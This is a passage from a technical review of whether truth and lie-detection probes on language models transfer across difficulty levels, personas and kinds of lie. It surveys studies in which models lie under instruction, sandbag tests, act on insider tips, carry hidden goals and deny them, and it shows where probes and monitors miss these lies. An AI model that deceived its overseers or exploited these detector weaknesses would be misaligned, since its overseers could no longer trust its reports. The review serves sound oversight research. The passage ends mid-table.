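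The type of training explains less, since instructed models in Jayabahu's game produced reversed probes just as rewarded ones did. Jayabahu compared eight pairs of rewarded and instructed models that behaved identically, and in every pair both models had an AUROC of 0.000 at the final layer. Supervised finetuning of the kind that Mallen and colleagues used might still have a different effect. One could test this by finetuning a model on the same 12 datasets so that Bob always gives the opposite of the right answer, and plotting the transfer score at every layer.

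### Without trusted labels from untruthful contexts

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on both kinds of context, but this requires labels that users don't have if they don't yet know when a model is lying. Without those labels, they can still take precautions, such as choosing a middle layer, or training several probes on truthful data, at different layers or with different prompts, and checking whether they disagree. In the case with AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986, the two probes ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders. Users could have seen this disagreement without knowing the secret bits, but they couldn't have told from it which probe to trust.

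The user can also create untruthful contexts by telling the model to answer falsely on questions whose answers are known. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes a probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with the model's instructions. In such data, the true answer and the instructed answer are different labels, so a probe can be trained to distinguish them.

It is doubtful that this protects against other kinds of untruthfulness. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on basic yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the probes' scores reversed. Adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data produced a probe that worked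 with and without the instruction.

They tested this sturdier probe on two role-play conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the probe's scores reversed again. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could read factuality at all, and persisted in the later ones, so choosing a middle layer would not have avoided it. Replaying a script written by another model also reversed the scores. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

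Some of these labels are open to dispute, because nobody can be sure of the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?". Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The reversal is not necessarily a fault in the probe, since the model may represent different things as true once it has taken on a role. In both conversations, the probe kept working on basic science questions, so a user who checked it only on those would have missed the reversal.

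## Transfer from easy to hard questions and generalization analogies

Nobody can label the questions for which a truth probe would be most useful, such as whether an AI system's plan for building a safe successor would work. Researchers therefore train probes on questions that people find easy, test them on harder ones with known answers, and hope that generalizing from easy to hard questions resembles generalizing from hard questions to ones nobody can check. The quirky-model tests with Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones used this method. Other researchers have tried it on ordinary models, with mixed results that depend partly on how they define "hard".

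### What makes a question hard

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures difficulty in seven ways. Six describe difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the cognitive skill required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh is how little probability smaller language models assign to the right answer, which mimics a supervisor weaker than the model under test.

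Success rates give a finer scale. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) uses one set of maths problems with ratings from human success rates and another with ratings from language models' success rates. Researchers usually compute such ratings with item response theory, a method from educational testing. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) applies its simplest form, the Rasch model, to language models' answers:

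P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is two units higher. Fitting all abilities and difficulties together keeps a question from looking easy only because strong models attempted it.

| Measure | Easy and hard examples | Weakness as a stand-in for uncheckable questions |
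|---|---|---|
| School grade | Third-grade and college science | Topics change along with difficulty |
| Human success rate | Chess puzzles that most players solve and that few solve | Covers only questions that some people can answer |
| A weak model's errors | Questions that small models answer well and badly | Small models may find different things hard than people do |
| Number of reasoning steps | Sums with one operation and with three | The tested model may be unable to do the extra steps |

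These measures often disagree. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations among theirs. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) computed Rasch difficulties for six datasets, using results from more than 4,300 language models on each. The rank correlation between these difficulties and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Probe performance also depends on the measure. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the predictions of linear probes had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people find a maths problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

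The most relevant questions for oversight are hard for people to label but easy for the model to answer. If a question is too hard for the model, the model has no knowledge of the answer for a probe to find.

### Easy training data for hard questions

Hase and colleagues trained Llama-2-70b on easy or hard questions and tested it on hard ones. They did this in three ways: by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning a small number of added weights, and by training a linear probe. Their score is the performance gap recovered, computed from accuracies on hard questions. The floor is the accuracy without any training, and the ceiling is the accuracy after training on hard questions. These are the results with examples in the prompt:

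| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| School science (ARC) | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| School science (ARC) | Cognitive skill | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| High-school and college science (MMLU) | School level | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| Trivia that combines facts (StrategyQA) | Reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
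| School maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The main finding is that easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. However, the interval for StrategyQA includes both zero recovery and recovery well above 100%. The results for grade and cognitive skill on ARC are much more certain, but the model already answered 86% of the ARC questions correctly without any examples.

On the full range of GSM8K questions, accuracy rose from 4.8% without examples to 56.2% with eight, but part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, which easy examples teach as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on how hard the examples were, so format alone could not explain those results.

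The linear probe used by Hase and colleagues reads the last token's activations from the middle and final layers, which together have 16,384 entries. It picks the answer choice with the highest score, so the test can't show whether a fixed threshold would carry over. Trained on 160 questions of mixed difficulty, the probe reached 89.5% on ARC, 53.0% on MMLU and 68.8% on StrategyQA. These scores are only 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points above the unsupervised ones, which leaves a small gap to recover. Hase and colleagues list prompting and fine-tuning, but not probes, as the methods with consistently high recovery.

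They also used probes to compare the practical value of easy and hard labels. If hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. If hard labels were also wrong twice as often, easy labels were the better choice on MMLU once 10% of them were wrong. These results are a good argument for training probes on clean, easy data even where experts can label some hard questions.

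Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. The third-grade and eighth-grade examples came from a different dataset that didn't cover the computer science and advanced maths in the college questions, so some of the decline may reflect the change of subject.

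### A challenge from model-based difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into ten equal parts by Rasch difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one part at a time and tested them on the others. Improvements were mostly limited to parts of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped on the neighbouring tenths, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the training part was much easier or much harder than the test part, models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

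They conclude that Hase and colleagues may have overestimated transfer, because many questions that people find hard are easy for models. This is a fair criticism of any claim about difficulty in general, but it is less damaging to the case for oversight, where the questions of interest are those that are hard for people but easy for models. Many models fail on the hardest tenth of questions by Rasch difficulty, so there may be little knowledge to bring out there.

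The two studies also differ in method. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of instruction-tuned models, which can damage abilities that a probe would leave intact. They measured improvement over the model before fine-tuning, but did not estimate how much training on the same tenth they tested on would have helped. On ARC, almost no training set improved accuracy on any part, so the near-zero scores there are weak evidence about easy data in particular.

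Transfer from easy to hard chess puzzles was disappointing, even though the puzzles' difficulty was based on human performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4-series models on puzzles with Elo ratings, which a chess website computes by treating each attempt as a game between player and puzzle. Models trained only on puzzles rated 800 or lower still did well overall, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning. High accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones may therefore reflect what the model could already do without that training.

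### Adding reasoning steps

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how many operations a model needs to check a statement:

| Kind of task | Simplest | Next | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | "The city of Paris is in France" | The same kind of claim with "not" | Two claims joined by "and" |
| Counting | How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five | How many of six are in each of two countries |
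| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred well among the three fact-recall tasks at layer 25. A probe trained on the simplest task also worked on lists of two cities but did much worse on longer lists. With two cities, the model can check both claims, while a longer list requires it to keep count. Poulis and colleagues tested this by training new probes on lists of different lengths. The in-distribution AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8 when the list grew from two cities to three, and hardly changed with four or five. If longer sentences were generally harder, the decline would more likely have been gradual.

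In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with one operation was less accurate on problems with two, and less accurate still on problems with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But these scores may mostly reflect how well the model can do the arithmetic. Wrong results in the data differ from the right ones by at most 10, the model cannot write out its working, and the study did not check whether it could solve the problems. Under one of the prompts, even a probe trained and tested on three operations scored only 0.59, so there was little signal for any other probe to detect. The clearest failure of transfer is therefore the one described earlier, from two-city to five-city lists.

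The results also depended heavily on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on them but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model and not a fixed property of truth directions.

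On the affirmative statements, Mallen and colleagues' rule of choosing the earliest informative layer would select layer 4 or an earlier one, but the layer 4 probe gets negated statements backwards. The rule helped with personas because late layers follow the model's output. With harder statements, the model may not have computed the answer by an early layer. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for recalled facts, but only later for arithmetic and longer counts.

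Asking the model to judge correctness improved transfer from two-step arithmetic to simple facts but didn't fix transfer from easy facts to long counts. Prefixes of the same length that didn't ask for a judgement, including a meaningless phrase, changed the probes' directions less and didn't bring the same improvement. These patterns held broadly across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, although the tasks that benefited from the instruction varied between model families.

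### Sixty-nine analogies

Clymer and colleagues treat the step from easy to hard questions as one of many generalization analogies. Just as aerospace engineers test parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before a flight, they use the GENIES project to test whether researchers can control generalization across measurable changes. They hope the same methods will work where researchers can't measure the result.

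The project's reward models score how well a response follows an instruction, not whether it is true. If the instruction is to give a wrong answer, the correct response is false. The results are therefore evidence about how concepts in general transfer, and only some of the results bear directly on truth.

The 69 shifts fall into eight categories:

| Type | Category | Example of source and target |
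|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Skill | Python programming to US history |
| Extreme | Response quality | Choosing between poor responses to choosing between good ones |
| Extreme | Difficulty | Easy maths to hard maths |
| Extreme | Similarity to training text | Ordinary Python to a version with altered rules |
| Extreme | Encoding | English to Spanish |
| Extreme | Context | Answering history questions to writing fiction about history |
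| Probing | Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions to instructions with a reward for disobeying |
| Probing | Spurious cues | Good responses that are short to good responses that are long |

The extreme shifts make the target very different from the source without testing for any particular error. Each probing shift tests for one error, such as imitating human misconceptions or preferring short answers.

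Clymer and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-30B with LoRA, and it did well on many extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, it chose the better response to 84% of US history questions, and after training on easy visual pattern puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones. One might conclude that it had learned a general concept of following instructions. But models with the same kinds of narrow training often failed on the probing targets:

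| Source | Target | Accuracy after source training (%) | Accuracy of choosing the likelier text (%) | Accuracy after target training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12 | 14 | 100 |
| Pattern puzzles | Problems that invite a typical human mistake | 13 | 37 | 100 |
| Python | Requests for wrong answers to science questions | 42 | 18 | 95 |
| Python | TruthfulQA | 59 | 41 | 94 |
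| Pattern puzzles | Imitating a user's mistakes | 94 | 52 | 97 |

The high scores after target training show that the model could learn these distinctions. Source training had instead taught it some other rule that happened to work on ordinary history and programming questions. A truth probe that always preferred true answers, however, would score near 0% in the third row, because the instruction there asks for false ones.

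### Why transfer between very different tasks was misleading

Good responses to ordinary instructions tend to be likely text, which has low perplexity. There are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so a given wrong answer is often harder to predict. On the source datasets for the extreme shifts, choosing the response with lower perplexity was right 78% of the time. A model that had learned to prefer likely text could therefore transfer from programming to history without having learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

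The errors fit this explanation. Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the low-perplexity rule's accuracy. The model's choices matched the rule on 70% of target examples and the correct answer on 66%.

However, Clymer and colleagues doubt that perplexity itself is the shortcut. If the model had learned the rule from its source data, it should rely on the rule most when the rule had worked best on that data. But the rule's accuracy on the source data only weakly predicted how much the two sets of mistakes overlapped (correlation of 0.2). When they trained on sources where the rule was usually wrong, the link with target accuracy disappeared but did not reverse. They suggest that models may favour features that are common in their original training text, such as the voice of a helpful or agreeable person, though they call their evidence for this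 weak.

Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule. So doing better on very different tasks is poor evidence that a larger model will avoid a specific error.

### The fifteen hardest shifts

The GENIES benchmark contains 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly. Mass Mean Shift, a form of difference in means, did best of the methods tested. It uses the outputs of the 48 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that best classify the source examples. It then checks whether the difference between two responses points in the same direction as the average difference between good and bad ones.

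Mass Mean Shift had a differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA and a ceiling of 48%. Random guessing scored −1%, so these figures correspond to average accuracies of roughly 63% and 55%. When Clymer and colleagues trained and tested on the target datasets, the order reversed, and LoRA scored 0.94 to Mass Mean Shift's 0.86. Linear discriminant analysis and plain difference in means had shown the same reversal. But among the methods that read internal representations, higher in-distribution accuracy was associated with better transfer.

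Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA is less general than it appears from the averages, because almost two thirds of the total advantage comes from one shift, the change from short good responses to long ones. LoRA kept choosing short responses there and was nearly always wrong, while Mass Mean Shift was right about 60% of the time. LoRA was also at a disadvantage because the shifts were picked from those on which fine-tuning had failed. Across all the extreme shifts, both methods scored 7%, and across all the probing shifts, Mass Mean Shift scored 14% and LoRA 9%.

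Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15, including TruthfulQA, requests for wrong answers, and offers of a reward for disobeying. The benchmark has two easy-to-hard shifts, one on general instructions and one on programming. On general instructions, training on easy examples beat the low-perplexity rule by 16% with Mass Mean Shift and 18% with LoRA. On programming, no method beat that rule. Similarly, fine-tuning on easy chess puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones.

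### From known answers to questions nobody can check

Success on hard questions with known answers is limited evidence, because somebody had to know the answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement. Both ARC's human simulator and its direct translator would pass such a test.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a probe tracks truth and that it tracks what a competent person would conclude. After a successful test,

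P(truth | success) = P(success | truth) / [P(success | truth) + P(success | human judgement)]

If a probe is equally likely to track truth or human judgement, and has a 90% chance of passing a test in the first case and 80% in the second, passing raises the probability that it tracks truth only from 50% to 53%. If the test uses questions that competent people usually get wrong, and a probe that tracks human judgement has only a 10% chance of passing, success raises that probability to 90%. Making the questions harder therefore adds little evidence unless human judgement also becomes unreliable.

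Such a test needs labels that don't come from human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, with labels taken from information about the writers. Human annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time, while language models did much better. The same pairs could be used to test a probe trained on easy questions, which would score about 60% if it copied human judgement. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest using next-word prediction, which language models already do better than people.

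*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises two further doubts. Future models may be so good at predicting people that training on human labels leads them to copy human mistakes, a problem today's tests capture only partly. Current models may have seen answers to today's hard questions in their training text, whereas superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in such text. Hase and colleagues likewise could not rule out that their models had memorised some test answers. Using questions written after a model's training would address memorisation, but not the difference between knowledge people have written down and knowledge only the model has.

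Recovery fell from 97% to 57% as Hase and colleagues moved from high-school to third-grade examples, so the size of the gap in difficulty also matters. This decline can't be extrapolated to unsolved scientific questions, because a scale of school grades doesn't measure how much harder they are. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label.

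Questions whose answers can't be checked may also contain features that are more prominent to a model than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on comparisons of numbers and applied it to harder material. On politicians' statements and similar claims from a fact-checking site, the probe's scores matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although the prompt asked about accuracy. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, may not have known whether many of the claims were true, but that wouldn't explain why the scores followed politics. The same kind of probe separated malicious from safe computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

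Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on questions with no definite answer, by mixing solutions to maths problems with political value judgements. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements scores in between. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% means that a method is equally confident about both. Every method that used no labels from the target, including the probe trained on easy comparisons, stayed below 60%. Without those labels, a user could not distinguish a confident score on a value judgement from a correct score on a maths solution.

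## Transfer from plain statements to a model's own lies

Experimenters can label "Paris is in France" as true by checking the facts, but to label a model's statement as a lie, they have to establish what the model believes. Most researchers who build lie detectors count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, so "I don't know your gender" can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another. Asking the model what it believes is unreliable because a model that has lied about something may lie about it again.

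Safety researchers worry most about lies that capable models might tell people to reach their own goals. Researchers lack confirmed examples of such lies, so they train probes on simple substitutes and test them on more realistic ones.

### From instructions to strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that probes trained on plain statements transferred very well to a model's own lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenter takes a fact such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" and presents it twice as the model's own answer, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a deceptive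 person". The experimenter discards the activations at the last five tokens, which could reveal whether the statement is true, and trains logistic regression on the rest to predict which instruction the model received. Since the answers are identical, the probe can only learn how the instruction changes the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this probe on longer scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model plays a trading agent that acts on a forbidden tip and then reports to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

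At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe reportedly caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-play dataset. In a replication, *Did you lie?* found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. An answer's score is the average of its token scores, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all answers, which gave long answers more weight than short ones. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2% but left the AUROCs unchanged.

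The method also worked less well on other data. Natarajan and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and only 0.374 on one where models deny known facts under pressure. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gives a truthful answer that hurts the company, and the probe flags it as deceptive. The probe may be responding to the model's departure from its assigned role, which is honest here.

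### Whether the model is lying at all

A probe can also score poorly on transfer because the target dataset contains few real lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt the labels.

A model may give a false answer without trying to deceive, just as a stick insect deceives predators without intending to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to answer wrongly when it sees that name. To show that it is trying to mislead Alice, one would have to change what she seems to believe and see whether the model adapts its answers.

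Second, the model may be writing fiction. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, it plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real or was trying to fool anyone. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, because its prompt also assigns the model a character.

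Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic answers, but some of those answers may have been sincere.

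We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. It is less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals avoids much of the difficulty of inferring the model's beliefs because the secret is in the prompt, but few realistic lies are so easy to label.

To confirm that a model lied, researchers can look for an admission in its chain of thought. However, a test that uses only such cases can't show whether a probe would detect a lie that the model doesn't admit there. *Did you lie?* describes the general problem as circular. Proving that a model's belief contradicts its statement is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect.

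### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. A model's belief here is whatever it consistently asserts when it isn't under pressure to lie.

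Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the datasets using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives AUROCs at 20% and 66% of the model's depth, for logistic regression trained on other data and for a probe trained on the same dataset:

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to claim, for example, that it is human | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
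| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question it can answer | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | The model denies knowing such an answer | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The last column uses activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, so the two columns don't use exactly the same input. The activations clearly contain information that separates the labels, but the transferred probes don't capture it. Some of that information may be a shortcut.

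In the knowledge dataset, a denial of knowledge is an obvious cue that a reply is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues count 125 denials among Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies, while most of its honest answers claim knowledge. Checking whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. Probe performance also depends heavily on the layer. The benchmark's own probe, trained on instruction pairs at layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, while a probe trained the same way at layer 40 reached 0.936. Yet at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary answers, the layer 40 probe caught none of the lies.

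The labels in the choice dataset may be wrong in places. *Did you lie?* had another model check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34% of those on lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect detector of belief would flag 66% of the labelled lies and 13% of the labelled honest answers, for an AUROC of

(1 + 0.66 − 0.13) / 2 ≈ 0.77

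The actual effect is probably smaller, because a wrong answer key doesn't always produce a wrong label. A model that believes the keyed answer but gives a different one is still lying, so labeling its answer a lie is correct.

### Models with verified beliefs

*Did you lie?* separates lies that a prompt requests from lies that a model has learned in training. For the first kind, the experimenters used trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that give various reasons to lie. They tested four detectors on 31 models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters:

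- the Apollo probe, trained on the instruction pairs described above
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions
- a language model that reads the transcript, including the chain of thought

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

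For learned lies, the experimenters trained 13 test models from two versions of Qwen. They gave a model a secret in its prompt, such as the user's gender, and told it to use the secret but deny knowing it. They then kept only the answers whose chain of thought showed that the model believed the secret, and fine-tuned the model on those answers with the prompt removed.

A model might learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so the researchers also tested the models on new tasks. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat users as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. These results make it more likely that the models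 hold the belief, but they don't prove that the models hold it every time they lie.

These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
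| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The experimenters trained new detectors on each test model, so the drop doesn't come from applying an old direction to changed activations. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy held up best, but its AUROC was no higher than the Apollo probe's. If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the Apollo probe's near-chance result is largely due to a badly placed threshold. The chain-of-thought reader reached 0.82, partly because the experimenters had selected lies that the chain of thought reveals.

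To test whether fine-tuning caused the failures, they also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt. The Apollo probe still did poorly (AUROC 0.68), so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached at least 0.90, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

### A dataset of 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve transfer with much more data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 28 families of transcripts with "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same conversation. These are easy to label without studying a particular model. The harder targets are "introspective" falsehoods, such as a model's false denial of a hidden goal. Labeling these requires knowing what that model believes.

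About three quarters of the rows come from existing datasets, with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The reply "No" is false after an honest answer and true after a deceptive one. If the four combinations of answer and reply are equally common, neither the answer nor the reply predicts the label on its own, so a probe has to relate the two.

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The probe's best AUROCs on two sets of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions. This is strong transfer, although it required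 some fitting to the target. The researchers used a more specific question on the second set because long episodes caused false alarms, and they set each threshold on the test data when they compared detection rates.

The introspective results were more mixed. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive topics, except on the smallest model. A probe that combines activations from many layers and tokens had a median AUROC of 0.908 on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from *Did you lie?*. It scored above 0.90 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails maths questions.

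These scores are much better than those in *Did you lie?*, but a better probe may not be the reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it didn't, which removed doubtful cases. They also tried a baseline that uses no probe and just compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a falsehood when asked. Its median AUROC was 0.913.

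Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe is right about the conversation it is applied to but would miss a goal that appears only in another context.

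### Falsehoods told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines lies relative to the ordinary assistant's beliefs, so a probe that perfectly tracked the beliefs of the character being played would have an AUROC of 0. The study includes 8,916 responses from three models and 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

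It tested eight earlier probes, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat. In the "own prompt" test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones the persona's. In the "shared prompt" test, both follow the persona's. A third test opposes truth to obedience. For example, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two candidates are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

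| Probe's training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, true and false | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat facts plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

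All but the last of these probes usually rank the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The last probe is the study's own, and its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising because truth and obedience also conflict in its training data. Its score of 0.976 on the persona test is better evidence, because its training data contain no personas. But a true answer after a persona prompt is also disobedient, so the probe could score well on both tests by detecting disobedience.

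A probe that passes this test can still rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on this test and on two others, one that set truth against likelihood and one that set it against a character's private belief. But its AUROC with the shared persona prompt was only 0.171.

### Directions from personas and from knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid dataset-specific shortcuts by training without labelled lies. They had a model play deceptive and honest roles, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of role as a "persona direction". On Llama 3.3 70B, an extended version of this method averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, while probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. The extended version also did better on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 and the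 probes scored 0.559.

To test whether the direction detects lies or wording, one experiment used only the replies "I do not know the answer." from the knowledge dataset, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction had an AUROC of 0.721, below the 0.733 that marked the top of the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a "knowledge direction". An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can. The researchers put the same scripted denials after all of them and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. Its score was barely above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so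 the direction could reflect some other difference between the questions.

Neither direction is ready for use as a lie detector. No method tested at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers caught more than 47% of the lies on average. In an outside competition, the sum of the two directions would have ranked 16th of 30 on the datasets that could be read, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs would have ranked fifth.

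### Wider training data or a better probe

These studies hold out different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable:

| Source of the probe | What the target changes |
|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | The deception occurs in longer scenarios, in the model's own words |
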